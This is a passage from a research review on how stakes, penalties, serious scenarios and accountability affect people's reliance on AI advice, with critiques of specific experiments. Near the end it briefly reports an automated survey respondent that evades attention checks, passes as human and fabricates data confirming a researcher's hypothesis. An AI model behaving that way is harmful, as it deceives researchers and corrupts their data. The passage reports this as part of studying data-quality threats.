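Haduong and Smith have reported different results in different versions of their paper. The first version, from 2024, reported that people used AI advice more appropriately when stakes were higher. The later version describes an experiment with 302 people in which higher stakes had small and mostly harmful effects. It seems to contain new data, since ChatGPT wrote some of the explanations that participants saw in January 2025.

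Each participant in the later experiment judged 24 hotel reviews, eight under each of three payment rules. One rule paid 50 cents for a correct answer. Another paid the same bonus but deducted 80 cents for a wrong answer, and the third paid the bonus only if the participant answered within 30 seconds. The experiment therefore compared a moderate bonus with the same bonus plus a penalty, and no participant worked without stakes. About a third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and the rest saw a written explanation from ChatGPT.

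With the penalty, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Their accuracy hardly changed. The effects on reliance depended on the explanation:

- With no explanation, they kept fewer of their right answers when the AI was wrong (a fall of 6%), with little change in how often they accepted right advice.
- With highlighted words, they accepted right advice more often and resisted wrong advice about as well as before.
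- With ChatGPT's explanation, they accepted less right advice (a fall of 5%) and resisted less wrong advice (a fall of 8%).

These differences are too small to support firm conclusions about any one group. Under each payment rule, a participant saw four reviews where the AI was right and four where it was wrong. Since people classify these reviews correctly only about 55% of the time on their own, each measure of reliance used about two reviews per person. Haduong and Smith describe the penalty's influence as minimal. In their statistical model, participants under pressure resisted wrong advice less, with no clear change in how often they accepted right advice. However, the regression tables give a single figure for pressure, which seems to combine the penalty with the time limit. The time limit had stronger effects, so it may explain much of the result.

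The task also made the penalty hard to avoid, even by thinking harder. Someone who was right 55% of the time would lose an average of 68 cents over eight reviews. Copying the AI would have lost them $1.20 on average, because the researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Haduong and Smith also topped up the pay of anyone who earned less than $20 an hour, which would have softened the penalty for participants who knew about this guarantee.

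In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where being careful did help, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. The two studies' findings on how people respond to higher stakes therefore don't really conflict.

A penalty can also change behaviour without changing how much is at stake. Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub*, tested this on 200 students at Ostfalia University in Germany. The students first completed 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half of them earned €5, received it in cash, and then faced an investment decision that could lose them €3. The others earned €2 and could gain €3. In both groups, the student chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make the decision:

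| | Chance of a bad result with the algorithm | Chance of a bad result with the expert | Students who chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might lose €3 | 30% | 40% | 77% |
| Might gain €3 | 30% | 40% | 91% |

Everyone ended up with either €2 or €5, and choosing the algorithm was worth 30 cents more on average in both groups. The threat of a loss reduced the share of people who chose the algorithm by 14 percentage points (95% interval from about 4 to 24), whereas Bizer and colleagues had expected an increase.

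They suggest that losing money one has already earned feels more serious than failing to gain it, and that people avoid algorithms more when the consequences seem serious. But a stronger dislike of losses is no reason to choose the expert, who was more likely to cause the same loss. Some students may instead have simply picked the larger percentage. Students facing a loss saw a 30% chance of losing with the algorithm and 40% with the expert, so this mistake would lead them to the expert. Students offered a gain saw a 70% chance of success with the algorithm and 60% with the expert, so the same mistake would lead them to the algorithm. Another group choosing between two human experts with the same percentages would show how many people make this mistake.

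The experiment suggests that people who receive money at the start and can lose it may behave differently from people who can only gain, even when the final payments are identical. A researcher who adds a penalty to raise the stakes would therefore need a comparison group that can gain the same amounts, to separate the effect of larger stakes from the effect of describing them as losses.

### Whether people think they can beat the AI

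Pay could produce results in both directions by making people try harder. Those who think they can beat the AI would put the effort into their own answers and rely on the AI less, while those who think the AI is better would use its advice more.

Holstein and colleagues' model of effort covers only the first of these responses, because in that model anyone who thinks the AI is more accurate follows it whatever the pay. Pay can increase reliance only if something is stopping people from following advice they believe is better. They might dislike algorithms or find it a nuisance to work out how to use one.

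Suppose that following the advice has a personal cost worth d in money. A participant then follows it when

(P_AI − P_H)(γ + β) + λ ≥ d

P_AI and P_H are now the participant's estimates of the AI's accuracy and their own accuracy. As before, γ + β is the amount at stake and λ is the value of the effort saved.

Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and that they are right 70% of the time. Following the AI saves them effort worth 1 cent, but they dislike following it by an amount worth 3 cents. If a right answer pays 10 cents more than a wrong one, following the AI raises their expected pay by 1 cent. Adding the saved effort makes 2 cents, which is less than 3, so they ignore the AI. If a right answer pays 30 cents more, the total is 4 cents and they follow it.

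Someone else thinks they are right 80% of the time and the AI 70%. They don't mind using the AI, and it saves them effort worth 2 cents. The left side is 1 cent when 10 cents is at stake, so they follow the AI, but it falls to −1 cent when 30 cents is at stake, so they don't. The same increase in pay has opposite effects on the two people. With a flat fee, the first term is zero, so their beliefs about accuracy don't affect the decision.

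This explanation fits the experiments by Arkes and colleagues and by Ashton if paid participants thought they could improve on the rule, which seems plausible. Neumann and colleagues note that many decision-makers believe they can spot when a rule will fail, although research on predicting people's performance shows that they usually can't. But Arkes and colleagues found the harmful effect of pay even among people who had been told that the rule was more accurate than human judgment. The explanation fits those participants only if they didn't believe what they were told, or thought they were exceptions.

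The formula also fits the results of Greiner and colleagues if most people thought the algorithm was better at estimating prices but were reluctant to use it. It could also explain why mentioning human expertise in the algorithm's description mattered most with fixed pay. If the description had mainly made people think the algorithm was more accurate, its effect should have been larger when accuracy paid more. If it mainly made them less reluctant to use the algorithm, it would matter most when they had little financial reason to do so. However, people with performance pay already relied on the algorithm more, so there may have been less room for the description to increase their reliance.

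The maze experiment also fits the explanation, since participants could find the right exit themselves if they made the effort. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with stakes asked for AI advice less often, which is compatible with the explanation, although many of those people may have trusted the AI and still decided to check it.

Shaw and Nave's results need a different version of this explanation. Their paid participants followed right advice slightly more and wrong advice much less, so a general belief about who is more accurate can't explain both changes. People who work through a reasoning question can often discover whether the AI's answer to it is right. Their belief about the AI then changes from one question to the next, and extra effort makes them more selective about which advice they follow. Extra effort would not have helped in the honours experiment, because participants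 had no way to work out which students the rule would fail for.

The explanation fits Haduong and Smith's experiment least well. If the penalty had made people rely on the AI more, they should have accepted right advice more often and resisted wrong advice less often, and the reverse if it had made them rely on the AI less. In the group with ChatGPT's explanations, people accepted right advice less often but also resisted wrong advice less often. Either the penalty made them worse at telling right advice from wrong, or the differences were due to chance. The explanation doesn't apply to Bizer and colleagues' students, because they chose between two advisers and couldn't improve the result by working harder.

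Most of these assessments were made after the results were known, by guessing what participants believed. Such guesses can be made to fit almost any result, so experiments that varied participants' beliefs or the aid's accuracy are a better test.

Neumann and colleagues came closest to testing the explanation directly. They showed some participants a short video on why decision rules predict better than unaided judgment, and expected pay to increase use of the rule among those who saw it and reduce it among those who didn't. The video did increase use of the rule, so it probably changed what people believed. But they found no evidence that pay had a more positive effect on people who had seen it. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because they had calculated that they needed 180 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and the difference in pay's effect between the two groups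 could easily be smaller than that.

*Decision aid reliance* (2011) reports on 403 students who used an aid that was right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, under one of four levels of pressure to perform. Reliance tended to rise with pressure up to a point and then fall, except with the aid that was right 90% of the time, which few students can have expected to beat. If beliefs about accuracy determined how pressure affected reliance, more pressure should have steadily increased reliance on a good aid and reduced reliance on a poor one. The result for the 90% aid fits that explanation, but the rise and fall at other accuracy levels doesn't. Each of the 20 combinations of accuracy and pressure had only about 20 students, so the exact shape of these curves is uncertain.

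A stronger test would vary the pay and measure what participants believe about their own accuracy and the AI's. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered trial that does both. The researchers planned to recruit 400 people to count objects in images, with and without an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. A correct answer pays 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Always copying the AI would earn an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per image. Participants also state how much they would pay to use the AI for another 30 images. The registry entry of 15 September 2026 lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of 7 October, and contains no results.

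Some features of the design will limit what the results can show. Participants report their beliefs only after working under their assigned penalty, which may have affected those beliefs. Asking them before they learn the penalty would avoid this. The price of the AI also never exceeds $1.05. If the AI raised someone's accuracy by ten percentage points, it would be worth about $1.13 to them under the smallest penalty and $1.88 under the largest. Participants under either penalty should then be willing to pay any price offered, so the procedure would give them no reason to report that difference in value.

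The planned sample of 400 participants is large enough to detect a change of 1.9 points in accuracy when people get access to the AI. But comparing the AI's effect between two penalty groups of about 133 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly five points.

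## Stakes that are described, simulated or social

Changing a participant's pay changes only how much money they can lose. Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment in which a wrong answer injures a patient or kills a civilian, so those who study such decisions may instead describe serious consequences in a story, simulate a danger, or tell participants that someone will judge their decisions.

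### Serious stories with the same prize

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a more serious story changes people's choices when the money stays the same. In November 2020, 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany imagined running a business that could use either an algorithm or human experts to provide a service. Each student read about one of six services. Mistakes in three of them (driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) could lead to death or wrongful imprisonment. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes for meal boxes and forecasting the weather.

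In every story, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service they chose succeeded. A draw from ten playing cards decided whether it did, with seven winning cards for the algorithm or six for the experts. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average, whether the story was about MRI scans or recipes.

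Filiz and colleagues expected students to think harder about serious decisions and so choose the algorithm more often. Instead, 50.7% chose it in the serious stories (36 of 71 students), compared with 70.8% in the others (51 of 72). The size of the difference is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 36 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues describe choosing the experts as "algorithm aversion", meaning that people prefer a human's judgment even though they know the algorithm is more accurate. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this choice, because the researchers excluded anyone who twice failed a test on the instructions.

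However, the stories differed in more than their consequences. Weather forecasters already relied on computers, while driverless taxis were still rare, so some students may have doubted that an algorithm would drive better. Some may also have objected morally to letting a machine assess a criminal case. Filiz and colleagues compared all ten ways of dividing the six stories into two groups of three, and the division by seriousness gave the largest difference. But every other division keeps two of the three serious stories together, so the comparisons overlap too much to isolate the effect of seriousness.

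Students also rated how serious their story was, from 0 to 10. The serious stories averaged 9.0 and the supposedly trivial ones 6.5, with recipes at 7.9. For each extra point, the chance of choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points. The 2.5-point gap between the averages would therefore account for about 10 of the 20 percentage points. Other features of the stories may explain the rest, although a single rating is a rough measure, which tends to make such a relationship look weaker than it is. Students gave their rating just before they chose, which may have made them pay more attention to the consequences.

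A cleaner test keeps the story the same and changes only the severity of the outcome. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) did this in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, with 709 people who had signed up for a flat fee of £1.50. Participants read about John, who was wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage by either a human or an algorithm, with mild or severe consequences. They found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable than the human's (2.59 against 2.81 on a five-point scale) and were more inclined to stop using the algorithm than to fire the human.

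The severity of the consequences changed the gap between human and algorithm on only one of nine measures. When the consequences were severe, people were less inclined to say that the human should get more training, while their wish to improve the algorithm stayed the same. One result out of nine could easily be due to chance. The null results are not very precise. If the researchers used their 16 versions of the story equally often, only about a quarter of participants judged a human. The experiment could then have reliably detected a change in the acceptability gap only if the change was larger than the gap itself.

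The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Renier and colleagues asked people to react to someone else's mistake after it had happened, whereas the German students chose between two options with known success rates. Neither experiment shows what people do when harm is really possible, but the student experiment suggests that people are less willing to use algorithms for some kinds of work, even at a small cost to themselves.

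Older experiments on automation also give mixed results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people planning a route relied less on automated help when the scenario described more dangerous roads. In a military navigation task, Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that people favoured an automated tool over a human adviser when the scenario made an attack more likely. But in the high-risk version, the human's suggestions always contradicted the record of past attacks and came without explanation, so people had good reason to ignore them.

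### Danger in a simulation

A virtual-reality experiment at Humboldt University of Berlin showed participants a simulated danger. They walked along a ramp, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, to repair equipment on an imaginary planet. First they had to work out which protective coating the ramp needed, if any. After a mistake the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't get back quickly enough fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white. Everyone worked at both heights and received €15 or course credit, however well they did.

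Of the 65 people in the analysis, 34 had an automated system that named the problem and the coating. The other 31 had one that only narrowed down the possibilities, so they still had to take some readings. The researchers measured how many of the necessary readings people took, and treated fewer readings as a sign of more reliance. People with the full recommendation took more readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, and took about four seconds longer on each repair. The other group took about the same number of readings at both heights. Ratings of trust in the system didn't differ between the heights.

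Participants knew they couldn't really fall. They rated the high ramp riskier than the low one but not extremely risky, and their ratings dropped during the session. Some of the extra checking may have come from nervousness about heights rather than concern about making a mistake. The automated system was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether danger helps people catch errors. The researchers also excluded three people who never took a reading, even though they had relied on the system completely.

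Experimenters can also threaten to waste participants' time, a small but real loss. Chancey and colleagues (2017) told some people that doing badly would lengthen the session without extra pay. In that group only, people's trust in the automation helped explain whether they followed it. Sato and colleagues (2020) made a similar threat and found no overall effect on trust or performance.

In the best-known staged emergency, reported in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room in a real building. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke,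 which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

Robinette, Li and colleagues reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that all 26 people in their main experiment followed a robot. In further trials the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and some people still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

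The volunteers hadn't been told what the study was about, so some may have believed the fire was real, but Georgia Tech's account doesn't give a number. Following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake in the main experiment, because the robot was pointing to a real exit and the way back led through a smoky corridor. The dark room is better evidence that people will follow bad advice in an emergency.

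Georgia Tech contrasts these results with earlier simulations, in which people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, describe similar experiments, in which people chose whether to let a robot guide them through a virtual maze. The staged fire may have made people rely on the robot more, whereas the high ramp made people check their system more. One possible reason is that people on the ramp could protect themselves by checking, while people in a smoky building would want to leave quickly. But the fire experiment also used a physical robot and a blocked route, unlike the simulations, and it had no comparison group that faced the same choice without an alarm. Fike, Wang and Bashir, in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of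 Risk*, point out that organisations increasingly use AI advice where risk and time pressure occur together. Experiments meant to inform such uses should vary the two separately.

### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) combined a serious story with a simulated task. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. They then flew a simulated drone over 12 places. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

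The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and the 423 online participants in the second did so 67.3% of the time. Overall, 72% of the students' first answers were right, but only 54% of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. For the online participants, the figures were 65% and 41%. The answers had no real consequences, since the students received course credit and the online participants a flat $4.50.

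Participants knew that nobody would die, but they reported taking the task seriously. Those reports are weak evidence in the online experiment, because the researchers had excluded anyone who said otherwise. The participants' answers are better evidence. They were more willing to change an answer from "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which suggests that the story had some influence on them.

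Holbrook and colleagues describe the results as overtrust, but participants had little chance of discovering that the advice was useless. The robot said that it could make mistakes without saying how often, and nobody told participants whether their answers were right. The random robot disagreed with them on six of 12 cases, which the researchers suggest might have made people suspicious. However, two observers who are each right 72% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will disagree on about five cases in 12. Hullman and colleagues ask whether participants could have worked out a better decision from what they knew. By that standard, many of these changes of mind weren't clearly mistakes.

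Everyone in the experiments read the same story, so the results can't show whether thinking about civilian deaths made people rely on the robot more or less. To find out, a researcher could give another group the same photographs and symbols with a harmless story, such as sorting warehouses by what they store.

### Having to justify a decision

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who may evaluate it. Unlike a bonus for accuracy, which depends on whether the answer is right, accountability makes the outcome depend on what the evaluator thinks. This often gives people a reason to be accurate, but the most accurate decision isn't always the easiest to defend.

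Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a participant working alone is right 70% of the time. If a reviewer criticises every mistake equally, the participant does better by following the AI. But if the reviewer is twice as harsh about mistakes copied from the AI as about the participant's own, following the AI brings 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units of criticism on average, and working alone brings 0.3. A participant who wants to avoid criticism will then ignore the more accurate AI. A reviewer who thinks it reckless to overrule an AI would create the opposite incentive, and a doctor's legal liability could also either encourage or discourage following the AI.

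Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tested whether managers use algorithms differently when outsiders will examine their figures. They paid 410 Mechanical Turk workers a flat $1 each to imagine owning a house and estimate its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report it on a business loan application. The workers then saw a valuation from an algorithm or a human estate agent and gave a final estimate. Half read that 90% of the adviser's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price. The table shows the average weight of advice for the algorithm.

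| | Deciding whether to sell | Applying for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy rate | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 90% accuracy rate | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When people weren't given an accuracy rate, they gave the algorithm more weight if a lender would see the figure. The researchers hadn't predicted this. They think people regard algorithms as objective and therefore easier to defend. A follow-up experiment supports this idea: people aiming to be objective favoured the algorithm over the human more than people aiming to be accurate did.

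The researchers had predicted that seeing the accuracy rate would increase the weight people gave to the algorithm's advice less than the weight they gave to the estate agent's, especially in the loan setting. In that setting, the rate raised the weight of the agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but did not raise the weight of the algorithm's, perhaps because it reminded people that algorithms make mistakes. The evidence for this prediction is modest, since the paper's one-sided p-value of 0.02 becomes about 0.047 in an ordinary two-sided test.

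The lender and the house were both hypothetical, so the accountability was too. Participants' concern about justifying their use of the advice averaged 3.8 out of 7 in the loan setting and 3.4 in the other. The advice was also always 6% below the participant's first estimate. Someone filling in a loan form may lower a figure to be safe, and the weight of advice would count that as reliance. Such caution can't be the whole explanation, because the estate agent's advice had about the same weight in both settings when no accuracy rate was given. Giving some participants advice above their first estimate would test the role of caution directly. Because the advice was based on each participant's own estimate, the results can't show whether giving it more weight made estimates better or worse.

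Researchers can make accountability real at little cost by telling participants that they will have to explain some of their decisions to an interviewer, and then holding the interviews. Researchers should keep the interviewer's opinion of AI hidden, because people adjust to what they think a reviewer wants. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research in which auditors who knew their supervisor's view became more likely to provide evidence that agreed with it.

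### Comparing a story with real money

All three substitutes seem able to change reliance, but not always in the same direction. Serious stories made students less likely to rely on an algorithm, and a simulated drop made people check automated advice more carefully, while the prospect of a lender's scrutiny made people more likely to rely on an algorithm. None of these experiments varied real payment. Filiz and colleagues offered the same €4 prize throughout, and the ramp, drone and house-price experiments paid people the same however they answered. The results therefore can't show how large a bonus would match the effect of a story, or whether money would cancel that effect.

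Two separate experiments at Ostfalia University come closest to comparing described stakes with real ones. Stories with serious stakes reduced the share of students choosing the algorithm by 20 percentage points. In Bizer and colleagues' experiment, the threat of losing €3 reduced it by 14 points with the same odds of success. But the tasks and payments differed, so the similar size of the two effects may be a coincidence.

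A direct test could keep the six stories and offer half the students a €4 prize and the other half a €40 prize. Choosing the human experts would cost 40 cents or €4 on average. In the original experiment, 49% of students with a serious story gave up the 40 cents, compared with 29% of the others. If that gap disappeared with the larger prize, the story would have affected only preferences too weak to outweigh a €4 loss. If the gap remained, it would be better evidence about decisions in which people have something to lose.

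Filiz and colleagues doubt that doubling the prize to €8 would make a notable difference, but they leave the question to future research. Answering it would take many more than 143 students. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, a study would need about 750 participants if the larger prize removed a 20-point gap, and about 3,000 if it halved the gap.

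## What small-bonus online tasks can establish

Most researchers who study reliance on AI recruit people who don't do the job in question. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about a third only simulated the AI. Such experiments can be good evidence that people can follow wrong advice, but not of how often professionals do.

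### Grading a claim

The table lists five kinds of claim, from the easiest to support to the hardest, and what each requires of an experiment.

| Claim | Stakes | Sample | Task | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can behave this way | Any | Any | Any that reveals the behaviour | Any |
| This mechanism produces the behaviour | Real, if the mechanism involves effort or money | People the mechanism could affect | One that lets the researcher vary the mechanism | Any that separates rival explanations |
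| This intervention increases or reduces the behaviour | Enough to outweigh the effort of checking | People about as good at spotting errors as the intended users | Similar difficulty and similar errors | Some right and some wrong advice |
| The intervention changes the behaviour by this much | Close to those of the job | Close to the intended users in skill and experience | Close to the real work | Close to the real system's |
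| Professionals do this so often | The job's own | A representative sample of the profession | The cases they normally get | The real system's |

One sound experiment is enough to show that people can behave in a certain way. In the simulated drone strikes, participants often abandoned correct answers when a robot giving random advice disagreed. This is worth knowing even though they weren't soldiers. But they had nothing to lose, so the experiment can't show that people with something to lose would do the same.

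To support a claim about a mechanism, a researcher has to vary the supposed cause, as Vasconcelos and colleagues varied effort and pay in their maze experiments. Crowd workers are suitable participants for such a test.

An intervention that reduces overreliance in an experiment will also reduce it at work only if nothing about the workplace reverses the effect. The experiment needs to include both correct and incorrect AI advice, because a warning that makes people reject all advice would reduce overreliance but still do harm. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over than its direction, because skill, effort and the AI's error rate can all change the size.

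Measuring how often tax inspectors, for example, follow wrong advice requires a representative sample of inspectors working on their usual cases with their usual system. No online task can establish that rate, even one that pays crowd workers a $1,000 bonus.

### An AI that is wrong half the time

Experimenters often make the AI much less accurate than any that people would buy, because a realistic AI gives very little wrong advice to study. If an AI errs on 2% of cases, a participant has to judge 500 cases to see ten errors on average. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the AI was wrong on exactly half the reviews, and in the film experiments it was almost always wrong.

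The AI's error rate also determines whether accepting everything it suggests is sensible for someone who would be right 80% of the time working alone.

| | AI wrong on 50% of cases | AI wrong on 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when accepting everything | 50% | 98% |
| Accuracy when working alone | 80% | 80% |
| Most that checking can earn per case, if a right answer pays £1 more than a wrong one | 50p | 2p |

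Accepting everything the AI suggests lowers this person's accuracy by 30 percentage points when the AI is poor and raises it by 18 points when the AI is good, so the same habit looks reckless in the first case and sensible in the second.

The last row assumes that checking finds and corrects every error. If checking takes effort worth 5p, it is well worth doing with the poor AI but not with the good one. When the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than 5p/0.02, or £2.50. If checking catches only half the errors, the threshold is £5. Many mistakes at work cost far more than that, so accepting everything from an AI that is right 98% of the time can still be reckless.

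Rescaling a laboratory result to a lower AI error rate can give a wrong estimate, because the error rate may affect how often people follow wrong advice. Suppose participants follow 40% of the wrong advice from an AI that errs on half the cases, so that they are misled on 20% of all cases. If they followed the same share of wrong advice from an AI that errs on 2% of cases, they would be misled on 0.8%. But people who hardly ever see the AI fail may stop looking for errors and follow 90% of its wrong advice. They would then be misled on 1.8% of cases, more than double the rescaled estimate, though still far below 20%.

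### What a larger bonus leaves out

Researchers often use payment to make an experiment more realistic. In a review of 97 papers, Kaur and colleagues found that 36 gave a purpose for using incentives, and realism was the main one. Money can make participants care more about their answers, but it doesn't give them a professional's knowledge. A professional may spot an error that a layperson would miss, or may wrongly believe they have spotted one.

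Professionals may also use the same system for years. If an AI errs on 2% of cases, a participant who completes 20 cases has a 67% chance of encountering no errors. A professional who handles 5,000 cases a year encounters about 100, and can learn which kinds of case to check if they find out about those errors. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time.

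A crowd worker on a fixed fee earns more per hour by hurrying, while a professional may be under time pressure because more cases are always waiting. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* predicts that people with access to AI will attempt more cases. An experiment with a fixed number of cases can't detect that benefit, so it may make relying on the AI look worse than it is.

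Finally, paying participants a bonus doesn't reproduce the harm a professional's mistake can do to someone else. An experimenter can let a participant's answers decide a stranger's pay, but losing a few dollars is much less serious than being wrongly accused of tax fraud.

### Laypeople and experts

Comparisons between laypeople and experts give some idea of how much these differences matter. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific to judge whether examples of praise for students followed good practice. After completing a training module, everyone judged 20 examples in each of five conditions: with no AI, with the AI's verdict alone, and with the verdict plus a written explanation, highlighted text or both. The AI was right 80% of the time.

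Chen and colleagues counted a case as overreliance when both the participant and the AI got it wrong. They report average rates of 66% for tutors and 74% for Prolific participants, but these averages include the condition with no AI, where nobody could rely on it. Without that condition, the rates are 70% and 80%. The table averages the four AI conditions, except in the last row, which compares the verdict alone with the verdict plus a written explanation.

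| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers where the AI erred, without AI | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong answers where the AI erred, with AI | 70% | 80% |
| Effect of written explanations on those wrong answers | +8 points | +4 points |
| Effect of highlighting on those wrong answers | −2 points | +4 points |
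| Time added per case by a written explanation | 4.5 seconds | 5.0 seconds |

The tutors were no better at the task than the Prolific participants, so a job title is a poor substitute for measuring skill. The tutors were also much younger on average (22 versus 39), which might explain some of the differences between the groups. The AI improved accuracy in both groups, by amounts that didn't differ significantly. Written explanations made both groups slower and more likely to repeat the AI's errors. Highlighting had opposite effects on the two groups, but each person saw only four wrong verdicts per condition, so this could easily be chance.

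*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) used the same judge-advisor design for crowd workers and 37 dermatologists. The crowd workers, who could earn a bonus for accuracy, dated paintings, identified cities, spotted sarcasm or guessed people's incomes. The dermatologists, who were unpaid, decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. Crowd workers changed their answers after AI advice in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the task, and dermatologists did so in 30%. Expertise may not explain the difference, since the tasks and pay also differed.

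The researchers also labelled the same advice as coming from either an AI or other people. With the AI label, crowd workers were about six percentage points more likely to change their answers in three tasks, but about six points less likely to do so with sarcasm, which they thought people were better at spotting than AI. Dermatologists changed their answers 29.7% of the time with the AI label and 29.8% with the human one.

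The AI label had no clear effect on experts, but the sample was too small to rule one out. In the statistical model, the label's effect was 0.14 for dermatologists and 0.16 for crowd workers, with margins of error of 0.60 and 0.13. It was clearer that both groups changed their answers less often when they had been confident at first, and more often when the advice was confident.

In these two comparisons, results from laypeople were a better guide to the direction of the clearer effects among experts than to how much experts relied on AI. The evidence on smaller effects is inconclusive.

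An effect that has the same direction in experts and novices can still help one group and harm the other. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to reject good advice and novices tended to follow bad advice. In one example, Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters used an algorithm less than laypeople did, and that the forecasters' accuracy suffered. A warning that makes everyone more sceptical of AI could improve laypeople's decisions and worsen those forecasters' decisions.

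### Participants who use AI, or are AI

Online participants can also hand the task to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise text and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30%. The share fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste.

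Newer estimates vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure represents only four people, and they couldn't confirm that any flagged answer came from a language model. They looked only for help with written answers, but many reliance experiments ask people to pick an option or enter a number, so participants can consult a chatbot without pasting anything.

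Asking people whether they used AI isn't a reliable check. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), 13 of 208 participants reported using outside help. When offered $1 for correctly predicting whether a detector would classify any of their writing as AI-generated, 29 said it would, though some of them may have expected a false positive.

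Some participants may not be people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that kept a consistent persona, made plausible typing mistakes and passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. It could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and produce data to confirm it, which would be especially damaging in an experiment. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that monitors its members. One of them works for Prolific, which runs such a platform, and another used to advise it.

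*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* describes a search for automated respondents among 5,200 participants on ten platforms. The researchers detected them in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and most looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were a much larger problem. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*, Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the detector. CloudResearch, which also supplies participants, reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that it found fully autonomous AI agents in less than 0.1% of its traffic. Both companies have an interest in reporting low numbers, and the true figures could rise quickly.

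Automated respondents would make the effect of stakes look smaller than it is. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that 23 language models averaged 68.1% accuracy with no bonus and 68.6% when promised 50 cents per correct answer. If 15% of a sample were automated and the bonus had no effect on their answers, a true effect of ten points among the humans would be measured as 8.5 points.

Participants who secretly use a chatbot cause a different error. Suppose the experimenter's AI raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, but 30% of the control group get equally good help elsewhere. The control group will score 66%, and the AI will seem to add 14 percentage points instead of 20.

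### How a bonus makes outside help tempting

An accuracy bonus pays people for right answers however they get them. Suppose looking up an answer would raise someone's chance of being right from 60% to 95%. On average, looking it up would earn them nothing extra under a flat fee, 3.5 cents if a right answer pays 10 cents, and 35 cents if it pays $1. Raising the bonus to make people think harder therefore also gives them more reason to get the answer from another source, such as an AI.

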